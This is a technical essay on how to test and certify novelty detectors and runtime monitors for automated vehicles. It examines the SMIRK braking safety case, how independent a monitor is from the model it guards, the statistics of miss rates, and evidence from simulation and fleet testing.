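| EASA concept paper on machine learning | Second issue, 2024; EASA opened a consultation on formal guidance in November 2025 | A system able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which its performance is guaranteed |
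| AMLAS | Published in 2021 as a method, not a standard | Six stages of evidence, from safety requirements to tests of the installed component |
| ARP6983/ED-324, for machine learning in aviation | Still a draft at the start of 2026 | A development process that can support certification |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Approved by an expert group in January 2026, with the final vote scheduled for June 2026 | A safety management system, a safety case, tests and reports from operation |

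Countries have six months to object after the UN adopts a vehicle regulation, so even a vote in June 2026 could not bring this one into force before the end of the year.

EASA's paper comes closest to requiring a novelty detector, because it calls for checking whether an input fits the training distribution, which is what such a detector does. But none of the seven texts sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for novelty detectors. AMLAS includes a 93% accuracy threshold for recognising pedestrians, but only as an example of how to write a requirement.

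The lack of a number is defensible because the miss rate a system can tolerate depends on how often it meets hazardous novelty and how well its fallback works. No single figure would suit both a parking system that stops within a metre and a lorry on a freeway. But engineers then have to derive the figure themselves. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes they have already done so, by breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards do not make this possible for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Henriksson, writing before ISO/PAS 8800 came out, likewise found that neither it nor ISO 21448 explained how to evaluate a safety measure for deep learning.

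A developer can therefore follow a standard without showing that a detector is good enough. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a runtime monitor as a "verifiable safety mechanism" under ISO 26262 and links it to several parts of ISO/PAS 8800. That may well be the monitor's role, but judging whether it is good enough also requires knowing how often it fails to raise an alarm when it should.

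### SMIRK: a detector that cancels the brakes

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Researchers and industrial partners in Sweden built SMIRK using AMLAS and a draft of ISO 21448. They restricted its operational design domain (ODD) to country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no traffic and at most one pedestrian.

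The safety case for SMIRK identifies two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which is called ghost braking. The safety case rates a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about ghost braking.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct that part of the image. If the mean squared error is above 0.004, SMIRK treats the input as novel, rejects the detection and does not brake. Otherwise, simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible (for example, that the pedestrian is not in mid-air). If it passes, SMIRK applies full braking.

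In most of the systems described so far, an alarm makes the machine more cautious, but SMIRK's alarm cancels the braking, so each false alarm on a pedestrian becomes a missed pedestrian. A good novelty detector in such a system would make the car less likely to brake for a Onewheel rider. SMIRK's designers assume that other systems in the car will deal with animals and other obstacles, and the safety case doesn't cover those systems.

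The developers chose the threshold so that the autoencoder would reject about as many validation images as there were outliers among them. At first they gave it the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a pedestrian and a cylinder, so they switched to the area around the detected object. Results were still unreliable at close range, so they turned the autoencoder off for anything nearer than ten metres.

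The simulator supplied eight human figures and five geometric shapes, which served as the novel objects. The developers trained both networks on images from the same set, which contained three of the figures. They used cylinders as non-pedestrians during development. Engineers from another company, who had not helped develop the model, then tested it on 208,884 images of three new figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) and two new shapes, cubes and pyramids.

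| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5 alone | With the novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the detector, the system would have failed the first requirement, so the safety case depends on the detector. It rejected every cube and pyramid. In complete simulated drives, SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian. It still hit the pedestrian in two of those scenarios, both of which began with the person no more than 20 metres ahead. SMIRK processed every image within 52 milliseconds, about half the 100 milliseconds between images.

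Within 80 metres, the detector also eliminated 307 false detections but rejected enough correct ones to add 2,762 missed pedestrians, all less than 50 metres away. These misses matter more than they would in an ordinary detector, because once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps treating that object as novel, however clear the later images are.

The written requirement in the third row of the table is that at least 99% of five-image runs have no more than one miss, so up to 1% may fail. But Borg and colleagues compare the result with a limit of 3% and conclude that SMIRK passes. Under the 1% limit, YOLOv5 passes on its own and fails once the detector is added.

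A more serious problem is that the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses in the published breakdown by figure. All three training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably reconstructed the worker's clothes badly. Each figure in the breakdown went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the close images should show the worker. On that basis, the worker's miss rate within 50 metres is about 8%, above the limit of 7%, but averaging over all three figures hides this. Borg and colleagues check the limits separately for children, whose miss rate is 0.81%, because YOLOv5 had the most trouble with children in the distance.

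The evidence supports only the claim that, in this simulator and on an almost empty road, the detector prevents braking for a few geometric shapes, with drawbacks that are acceptable on average if a driver is ready to brake. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated non-pedestrians vary very little, and they say nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. Still, unlike Waymo's recall reports, the paper gives the threshold, the test data and the errors in enough detail for outsiders to find faults in the argument.

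### When the monitor fails with the model

YOLOv5 missed the construction worker in only 54 images across all distances, so sharing the training figures hurt SMIRK by causing false alarms. The greater danger for most monitors is that they miss the same inputs as the model they guard. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) lists design principles from a French research programme whose partners include Airbus, Renault and Thales. One is that a monitor must not fail in the same way as the AI it monitors if this could endanger safety.

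Suppose a car meets 1,000 novel objects and would respond dangerously to 100 of them. Its novelty detector misses 100 of the 1,000. If the misses are spread evenly, they include 10 of the objects the car would respond to dangerously. But if whatever misled the classifier also misled the detector, they might include 60. The miss rate is 10% in both cases, but the second car makes six times as many undetected dangerous errors.

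The close-up Onewheel rider looks like a pedestrian, which misleads both the classifier and detectors based on the classifier's features. In such cases, the factor of ten that the engineers assigned to the detector may shrink to less than two, even though its benchmark score is unchanged.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish "filters", which are part of the model, from "wrappers", which use a second algorithm. Filters need less computation, but their performance depends on the model's. They write that wrappers make independent predictions, but using a separate algorithm does not guarantee independent errors. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but it was trained on the same images as YOLOv5, uses the same camera, and runs only after YOLOv5 has found a pedestrian, so it cannot help when YOLOv5 misses someone.

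Making a monitor more independent usually involves a trade-off. A laser scanner does not share the camera's blind spots, but it adds hardware. A network pretrained on other data, like the DINO model in the missed-person monitor, may recognise objects that the first network confuses, although two networks trained on pictures from the web could still share blind spots. Simple rules avoid learned blind spots. Kaakai and Raffi built a rule-based monitor for a Renault factory, where a network inspects photographs of welds. They first altered the brightness and sharpness of images to find the limits at which the network's performance dropped, then wrote rules that raise an alarm when an image falls outside them.

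LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated this monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of disturbance, it detected 90% to 100% of the images with medium or heavy disturbance, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. This is useful evidence, partly because LNE had not built the monitor. But the test measured how well the monitor detected disturbed images rather than wrongly classified welds, and rules about brightness and blur would not detect a new kind of defect in a sharp, well-lit photograph.

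Complete independence is not always desirable either. The ensemble that predicted so well when a simulated car would leave the road consisted of copies of the driving network trained on the same data. It worked because the copies' outputs differed where that data gave too little guidance. A monitor that takes no information from the model cannot detect when the model is uncertain. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the monitor misses inputs that the model gets dangerously wrong. For any design, this miss rate includes failures shared by the monitor and the model, provided that the test inputs contain the kinds of novelty that cause them.

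Kaakai and Raffi add a reason to test whole sequences. They argue that a well-designed industrial system has no single point of failure, so one wrong output should not cause an accident. The risk grows when a model stays wrong for some time, because another part may then fail too. They propose combining checks on the present input and the recent past with forecasts of the near future, but had tested only the present-input checks when they published.

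### What research papers leave out

Few of the papers that a safety engineer could cite report these measurements. Hodge and colleagues reviewed novelty detection research from the standpoint of safety assurance and found that some authors equate "novel" with "unsafe" and judge a detector's safety by its accuracy or detection rate. The reviewers object that a system can operate safely in an unknown situation, and that 99% accuracy does not guarantee safety if the remaining 1% leads to serious hazards.

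They illustrate the first point with a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Ceiling colour has no bearing on the task, so the robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but neural networks often become highly uncertain there. An alarm would stop the robot needlessly, and this would happen again in every room of the building.

The review also finds that most research examines how novel data affect the learned component, not the system around it. Very few papers report a detector's running time, and even fewer consider the worst case. Safety engineers need the worst-case time because a detector that is fast on average could still be too late to flag a critical object. Hodge and colleagues call for a standard that defines how to measure and verify these detectors, which would fill part of the gap left by the texts in the table.

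Without system-level research, the engineer in the Onewheel example has no value for *r*, and the value for *m* may describe harmless objects. Citing more papers that study only components would not solve either problem.

### Uses beyond the emergency brake

Hodge and colleagues are nevertheless strongly in favour of novelty detection, which they expect to become a vital part of safety for autonomous systems. Much of their case concerns its use before and after a drive. When engineers write the specification, they have to define what counts as novel, which forces them to state limits, such as the heaviest rain or the strongest wind in which the system should work. During data collection, detectors can reveal mislabelled images and conditions that the training set barely covers.

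During development, a cluster of high novelty scores can show that a model has learned part of its ODD poorly. Engineers can then collect more examples or narrow the ODD to exclude that region. The release test can also include the frequency and accuracy of the detector's alarms. In operation, a detector can react to a sudden change, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, or reveal a slow one, such as plants growing around a farm robot.

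Most of these uses require less of a detector than triggering a fallback does. Some methods estimate uncertainty from several networks, or from repeated runs of one network with parts of it switched off. Hodge and colleagues similarly consider these approximations adequate for verification and for systems with low integrity requirements, but not for most safety-critical uses in operation.

The review gives little evidence for these benefits. It matches dozens of methods to the stages of development where each could be useful, but that doesn't show that using them made any vehicle safer. SMIRK is a small example of the possible benefit. If its developers had used the autoencoder's scores to examine the data before fixing the design, the construction worker would probably have stood out, and they could have added people in work clothes to the training images.

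Alarms can also show that a safety case is out of date. Every safety case rests on assumptions about where and how people will use the system, and Hodge and colleagues want systems to log any evidence in operation that contradicts those assumptions. Suppose the engineers assumed that a car would meet an unidentified road user once in 10,000 hours, but staff who review the recorded alarms confirm one in every 1,000 hours. Even if the detector is far too unreliable to control the brakes, those confirmed cases show that the assumed rate was at least ten times too low, because any cases the detector missed would make the true rate even higher.

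## How much evidence a readiness claim would need

The rate of hazardous novelty determines how often a car needs its novelty detector. To estimate an accident rate for a safety case, engineers multiply that rate by the probability that the detector or its fallback then fails. They can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the amount of testing that would justify relying on the detector.

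### The risk as a product

With *h* hazardous novelties an hour, a miss rate of *m* and a probability *r* that the fallback works after a correct alarm, the protection fails with probability

*q* = 1 − (1 − *m*)*r*,

so hazardous novelty causes *hq* crashes an hour.

Suppose hazardous novelty arises once in 10,000 hours and the target is Dietterich's one death in 100 million hours. If every unhandled case kills one person, the detector and fallback combined may fail in only one case in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of hazardous novelty, with a fallback that never fails, misses one case in 20, which means one death in 200,000 hours, or 500 times the target rate. If the fallback also fails 5% of the time, the death rate is 975 times the target. A better detector alone cannot meet the target, because even if it missed nothing, the fallback would have to fail no more than once in 10,000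 alarms.

The assumption that every unhandled case is fatal is too harsh. If one in a hundred kills somebody, the protection can be allowed to fail once in 100 cases, and the 95% detector with a perfect fallback fails only five times as often as allowed. For ordinary American driving in 2013, the research organisation RAND gives 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 70 injuries for each death. That ratio may not hold for novel hazards.

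The target is also much stricter than human driving. At 30 miles an hour, 100 million hours is 3 billion miles, and American drivers at the 2013 rate would have about 33 deaths over that distance. A car that only had to match them could let its protection fail about once in 300 times, and the 95% detector would fail 15 times too often. The protection would have to be even more reliable than that, because the cars will also crash into familiar things, and those deaths count toward the same total.

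False alarms add *fc* fatal crashes an hour, where *f* is the number of false alarms an hour and *c* is the chance that a false alarm kills somebody. If there is one false alarm in 1,000 hours, and one false alarm in 100,000 kills somebody, this term alone reaches the strict target.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose testers confront a detector with *n* independent hazardous novelties and it misses none. A detector with a true miss rate of *m* would do this with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, testers need enough cases to make such a lucky run at most 5% likely:

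(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*).

For small miss rates, this is roughly 3/*m*. The table also shows how much driving it would take to encounter that many cases if one occurred every 10,000 hours.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases with no misses | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million |

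The strict target corresponds to the last row. If the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's flood recall each drove 15 hours a day, they would take more than 14 years to reach 300 million hours. The same test can cover the fallback if testers count a case as failed when either the detector or the fallback fails.

RAND researchers applied this reasoning to whole cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their calculation that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

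These are minimum figures. If the detector misses one case, ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 473 cases instead of 299. A detector also has to be much better than the claim requires to be likely to pass. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one case in 2,800. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, recommends testing for three to ten times the interval between mishaps. For one critical mishap in 100 million miles, he arrives at a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

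### A clean record and the next surprise

A perfect test record supports a weaker prediction than it might seem to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails. After watching it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the probability of another *t* failure-free hours at

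*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing, unless the observer has strong independent reasons to expect the program to be reliable.

A good track record with other products provides less of this confidence than a company might hope. If a company's last eight detectors all met their targets and nothing else is known, the corresponding formula, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its own. Littlewood and Strigini add that this figure is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in an important way.

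Their calculations also require test cases that are statistically representative of later use. Koopman shows how much this can matter by comparing two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each appearing once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles, engineers would have seen only about 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles. Koopman suspects that real roads have a "heavy tail" like this, in which a huge number of individually rare events add up to a large risk.

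A heavy tail doesn't by itself spoil a measurement of the miss rate. A thousand surprises met at random are a fair sample whether there are 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000, even if none of them ever recurs. But the measurement can mislead once engineers use those surprises to improve the detector. If there are 100 kinds, a detector adjusted until it catches all thousand is well prepared for the next thousand. If there are 100,000, about 99% of the next thousand will be of kinds it hasn't met, so its perfect score on the first thousand is little evidence that it will catch them.

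Engineers can get some idea of whether a system faces few kinds of surprise or many by counting the recorded surprises whose kind has appeared only once. By a standard statistical estimate, the share of these in the record is roughly the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. That share would be close to zero with Koopman's 100 kinds and 99% with his 100,000. However, people may disagree about whether two surprises are of the same kind.

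Even a fair sample goes out of date because the world keeps changing. This is partly why Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts that anyone will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future. He also points out that ordinary things can combine in surprising ways. For example, a car should stop and then proceed when the way is clear if a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns it round.

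Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that automated vehicles need a way to detect surprises, because driving them and fixing each failure may never make them safe enough. If he is right, cars need a detector because of the same heavy tail of rare events that makes one so hard to test.

### Updates that undo the evidence

Software teams rarely leave a system unchanged for 300 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on how much danger it could add. They think confidence in a repair can come only from running the program for a long time afterwards without trouble.

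Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures when the 40th failure occurred. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the ones that remain take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

An update to the driving software can also make an unchanged monitor less effective. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They trained a network to drive by trial and error and saved five versions of it at different stages of training. Their monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software, not a novelty detector, to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes.

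They ran each version on 2,400 trips without the monitor, then replayed the recorded trips with it. The table compares the two versions that drove best without the monitor.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic: crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles: crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
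| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the later version had 26% fewer crashes on its own but 18% more with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call it "illusory" to measure the two factors of the risk separately and multiply them. Applying the monitor's old success rate to the later version would have underestimated its crash rate with the monitor, averaged over all traffic conditions, by 39%.

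The simulated car crashed every few kilometres at best, and Terrosi and colleagues present their result only as proof that the effect can happen. But there is good reason to expect it with novelty detectors. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alarms in training would make the effect worse, and fleets use alarms in almost exactly this way when they retrain on the scenes a detector flags. Suppose a car meets 100 hazardous novelties and its detector catches 80. Engineers retrain the car on the flagged scenes, and it learns to handle 60 of them. Of the 40 hazards that remain, the detector catches 20, so its miss rate has risen from 20% to 50% even though the detector is unchanged. Retraining has reduced the number of alarms, but the detector still misses the same 20 hazards, so the number of crashes has not fallen.

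The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but misses come in clusters. Suppose testers gather 30,000 cases at 300 sites, 100 at each, and the detector either catches everything at a site or misses everything there. The testers then have in effect only 300 independent cases, enough to rule out a miss rate of 1% but not 0.01%.

### Collecting dangerous novelty

Hazardous novel situations arise far too rarely in ordinary driving, so a test programme has to start by collecting them. People outside the company would look for unfamiliar objects, conditions and arrangements. They would run the car's software on each one with the detector switched off, in a simulator or on a closed track, and label the case hazardous only if the car did something dangerous. Existing benchmarks lack this label. The label applies only to the version of the system tested, because an update may make a hazardous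 case harmless or the reverse.

Testing the detector on 299 such cases without a miss would support the claim that it misses less than 1% of hazardous novelty. If the testers record the whole approach to each object, they can also check whether the alarm comes in time to brake. An average can hide a weak group, as it did with the construction worker in SMIRK's safety case. Getting the same assurance for each of 20 groups would take 5,980 cases.

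The developers must not see the test cases or be able to retry repeatedly. Suppose a company submits 20 different detectors to the same 299 hidden cases, and each detector has a true miss rate of 1%. Each detector has a 5% chance of passing without a miss, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The organisers therefore have to count attempts and replace the cases. Hodge and colleagues likewise want independent testers to verify a learned component before deployment.

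Keeping the collection secret makes the measured miss rate and warning time more credible, but it does not make the collection representative. Outsiders will find strange vehicles and animals more easily than combinations such as Koopman's construction worker with a stop sign. The collection also contains no ordinary driving, so it cannot be used to measure false alarms. It can test the fallback only if the alarm can control the car.

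### Simulating rare events

Simulators can produce rare situations on demand, but engineers then have to correct for having made them common. In the method Dietterich recommends, they estimate how likely each situation *s* is in normal operation, *P*(*s*), and choose a different distribution, *Q*(*s*), that makes harm much more frequent. They run *N* simulations drawn from *Q* and give each run that ends in harm a weight of *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*):

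probability of harm ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*).

Suppose a mattress lies in the road on one trip in 10,000, and the simulator puts one there on half of all trips. Each crash into a mattress then counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated trips produce 50 such crashes, the estimate is one crash in 100,000 trips. Dietterich reports a study of runway detection in which 57.2% of the simulated cases chosen this way were failures, compared with 0.6% under ordinary sampling.

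Simulation can support the claims about catching hazardous novelty, warning time and the fallback, because the alarm can control the simulated car without anyone getting hurt. Its weak point is the estimate of *P*. If mattresses are ten times as common as assumed, the true risk from them is ten times the estimated risk, and nobody can estimate *P* for an object that nobody has thought of.

Engineers can check part of a simulator's realism against recorded driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a formula with one or two parameters fits the rare, risky end of driving behaviour in recordings of human and automated vehicles from several continents. If dangerous braking and swerving are much rarer in a simulator than the formula predicts, the simulated traffic is unrealistically safe. This check covers how ordinary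 traffic behaves, but not how often strange objects appear or how a camera would record them.

### Silent running on a fleet

In silent running, the detector runs on real cars, but the cars ignore its alarms. A few thousand hours are enough to measure the false-alarm rate. If there are no false alarms in 3,000 hours, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per 1,000 hours on those roads. This is the best available evidence for the false-alarm claim, and it comes from the roads where the detector will be used. Conformal methods can also limit false alarms, but only while new inputs resemble the data set aside for calibration.

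Analysts have reviewed alerts on this scale before. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an American field trial of collision warnings in ordinary cars. The equipment recorded continuously, ten times a second, with matching video. Analysts used the recordings to sort the outcomes into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences.

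The evidence must separate missed alarms from false alarms. Suppose a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, and so is right 99.99% of the time. If only 40 of the decisions called for an alarm, four misses would mean a miss rate of 10%, while four false alarms would mean a miss rate of zero. A log that records only "four errors" doesn't show which kind occurred. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious uses of such coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

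A detector's misses are harder to find than its false alarms because no alarm marks them. Reviewing random footage would turn up one hazardous novelty in 10,000 hours. Reviewers therefore have to look for signs of near misses, such as hard braking, sudden steering or a takeover by a safety driver. If these lead them to 40 hazardous novelties, and the detector raised a timely alarm for 30 of them, its estimated miss rate is 25%. That estimate is too low if the detector is more likely to miss hazardous novelties that leave no such signs.

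Dietterich describes an easily overlooked near miss in which a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car, and the car's log shows that it stayed the required two metres away. To recognise the danger, reviewers have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. They face a similar question when a safety driver brakes, since a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing the path the car would have taken, but they warn that the answer depends on the model used.

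Silent running leaves the fallback untested, because the alarm never triggers it.

### Driving with and without the detector

The most direct test of benefit would be to switch the detector on in half of a fleet and compare the accidents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest benefit, such as a 10% reduction in injuries, researchers would need about 1,500 injuries in the group without the detector. At the American rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, each group would have to drive nearly 2 billion miles.

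Testing a monitor takes far fewer runs when they are paired in a simulator, because the two runs in each pair differ only in what the monitor does. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulator's state at many points in each episode, then restored each saved state and tried different responses from it, running 128,340 continuations in total.

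The value of an alarm depended heavily on what the system could do in response. One network failed in 66 episodes on altered versions of its tasks. In 14 of these, simply continuing from some saved point would have given a reasonable chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm froze, sometimes released its grip and pulled back, raised the number to 34. Under some other conditions, the script made success less likely.

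Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping the arm and starting again is worthwhile. Even a detector that recognised every failing episode immediately could raise false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes before the losses from needless restarts exceeded the savings from early stops. Standard measures of detection and timing favoured the real monitors in 61 of 75 verdicts, but acting on their alarms did not prove better than ignoring them in any of 15 comparisons.

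The losses counted here are time and resets, and every failure was an episode in which the arm ran out of time. If a failure could injure somebody, many more false alarms would be worth accepting. The same method still applies to cars, with crashes counted instead of lost time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a related measure called safety gain, which compares a perception system with and without its monitor, and also considers the monitor's effect on availability.

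A paired comparison gives the strongest support for the claim that the alarm leads to a fallback that lowers risk, but it doesn't show whether simulated traffic reacts to a braking car as real drivers would. Even Terrosi and colleagues, who paired their runs carefully, designed a test in which the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause one.

### Testing again after every update

To keep the evidence for the readiness claims valid, engineers would have to repeat the hidden test, the simulations and the paired comparison after each update to the detector or the driving software. They would also have to run the new version silently before its alarms control anything. Updates also limit how much anyone can learn from driving alone. With monthly updates, the fleet of 3,791 vehicles driving 15 hours a day would meet about 173 hazardous novelties per version. Even if a detector caught them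 all, engineers could only rule out miss rates above 1.7%, which is 170 times the rate the strict target allows.

Some evidence may carry over from one version to the next. Salako and Muhammad describe statistical methods that use safe operation before a change to support claims about safety after it, provided engineers can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption has to hold for the car and its monitor together, and the results of Terrosi and colleagues show why a better driving network is not enough to justify it.

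Salako and Muhammad also describe staged deployment, in which a company starts with little driving and expands as the record of safe operation grows, so that few people are exposed while confidence is low. To manage the expansion, engineers need alarms and reviews that update a numerical estimate of the failure rate, but according to *CUBICS* (2026), runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint. Staged deployment also tends to reveal the rarest hazards last, since a small fleet is unlikely to encounter them.

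### Does a modest claim need less?

Defenders of novelty detectors can object that this programme tests a stronger claim than anyone needs to make. A detector might only have to remove nine-tenths of the risk from hazardous novelty, or half of it, and leave the rest to other safeguards. By the table above, 29 cases without a miss support the first claim and five support the second, assuming a perfect fallback. A fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would meet 29 cases in less than ten months. Even if the detector misses five of 20 cases, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches more than half.

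The objection is correct about the sample size, and it makes useful claims practical to test. But other safeguards then have to cover the remaining risk. In the example with the strict target, the protection as a whole may fail only once in 10,000 times. If the detector reduces the risk by a factor of ten, the other safeguards have to reduce it by a factor of 1,000, and the detector has to achieve its factor of ten on the cases they fail to handle. Those cases arise once in 10 million hours, so the fleet would have to drive 290 million hours to observe 29 of them, almost as long as before.

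Engineers can avoid this only by assuming that the detector does as well on the leftover cases as on hazardous novelty in general. Terrosi and colleagues found that detectors did worse on such cases in their simulator, and Littlewood and Strigini give a general reason to expect this. Some inputs are intrinsically harder than others, so when one safeguard fails on an input, a second is more likely to fail on it too, even if it was built separately.

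A modest claim is easier to support when the detector is added to a car that people already accept without it, because the company then has to show only that the detector helps and does no harm. How hard that is depends on how safe the car already is. In the invented example with one false alarm an hour, the detector was worthwhile as long as fewer than about one false alarm in 14,000 caused a crash. Showing this would take about 42,000 harmless false alarms, or 42,000 hours. If a car already meets the strict target and has one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the detector would double the risk if one false alarm in 100,000 killed somebody. Showing by counting that the rate is lower than that takes about 300,000 harmless false alarms, or 300 million hours again.

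Engineering arguments can replace much of the counting when the fallback is simple. If an alarm only makes a car ease off the accelerator, engineers can calculate how little the gap to the car behind will shrink. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that prior knowledge helps substantially if a vehicle's design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Koopman's preferred design aims for this by making a simple checker, written as conventional software, entirely responsible for safety, so that the learned driver needs less scrutiny. A rule that limits a parking car to walking pace could be such a checker, but a novelty score computed by a neural network could not, because engineers have no simple specification to verify it against and would have to measure its miss rate by testing.
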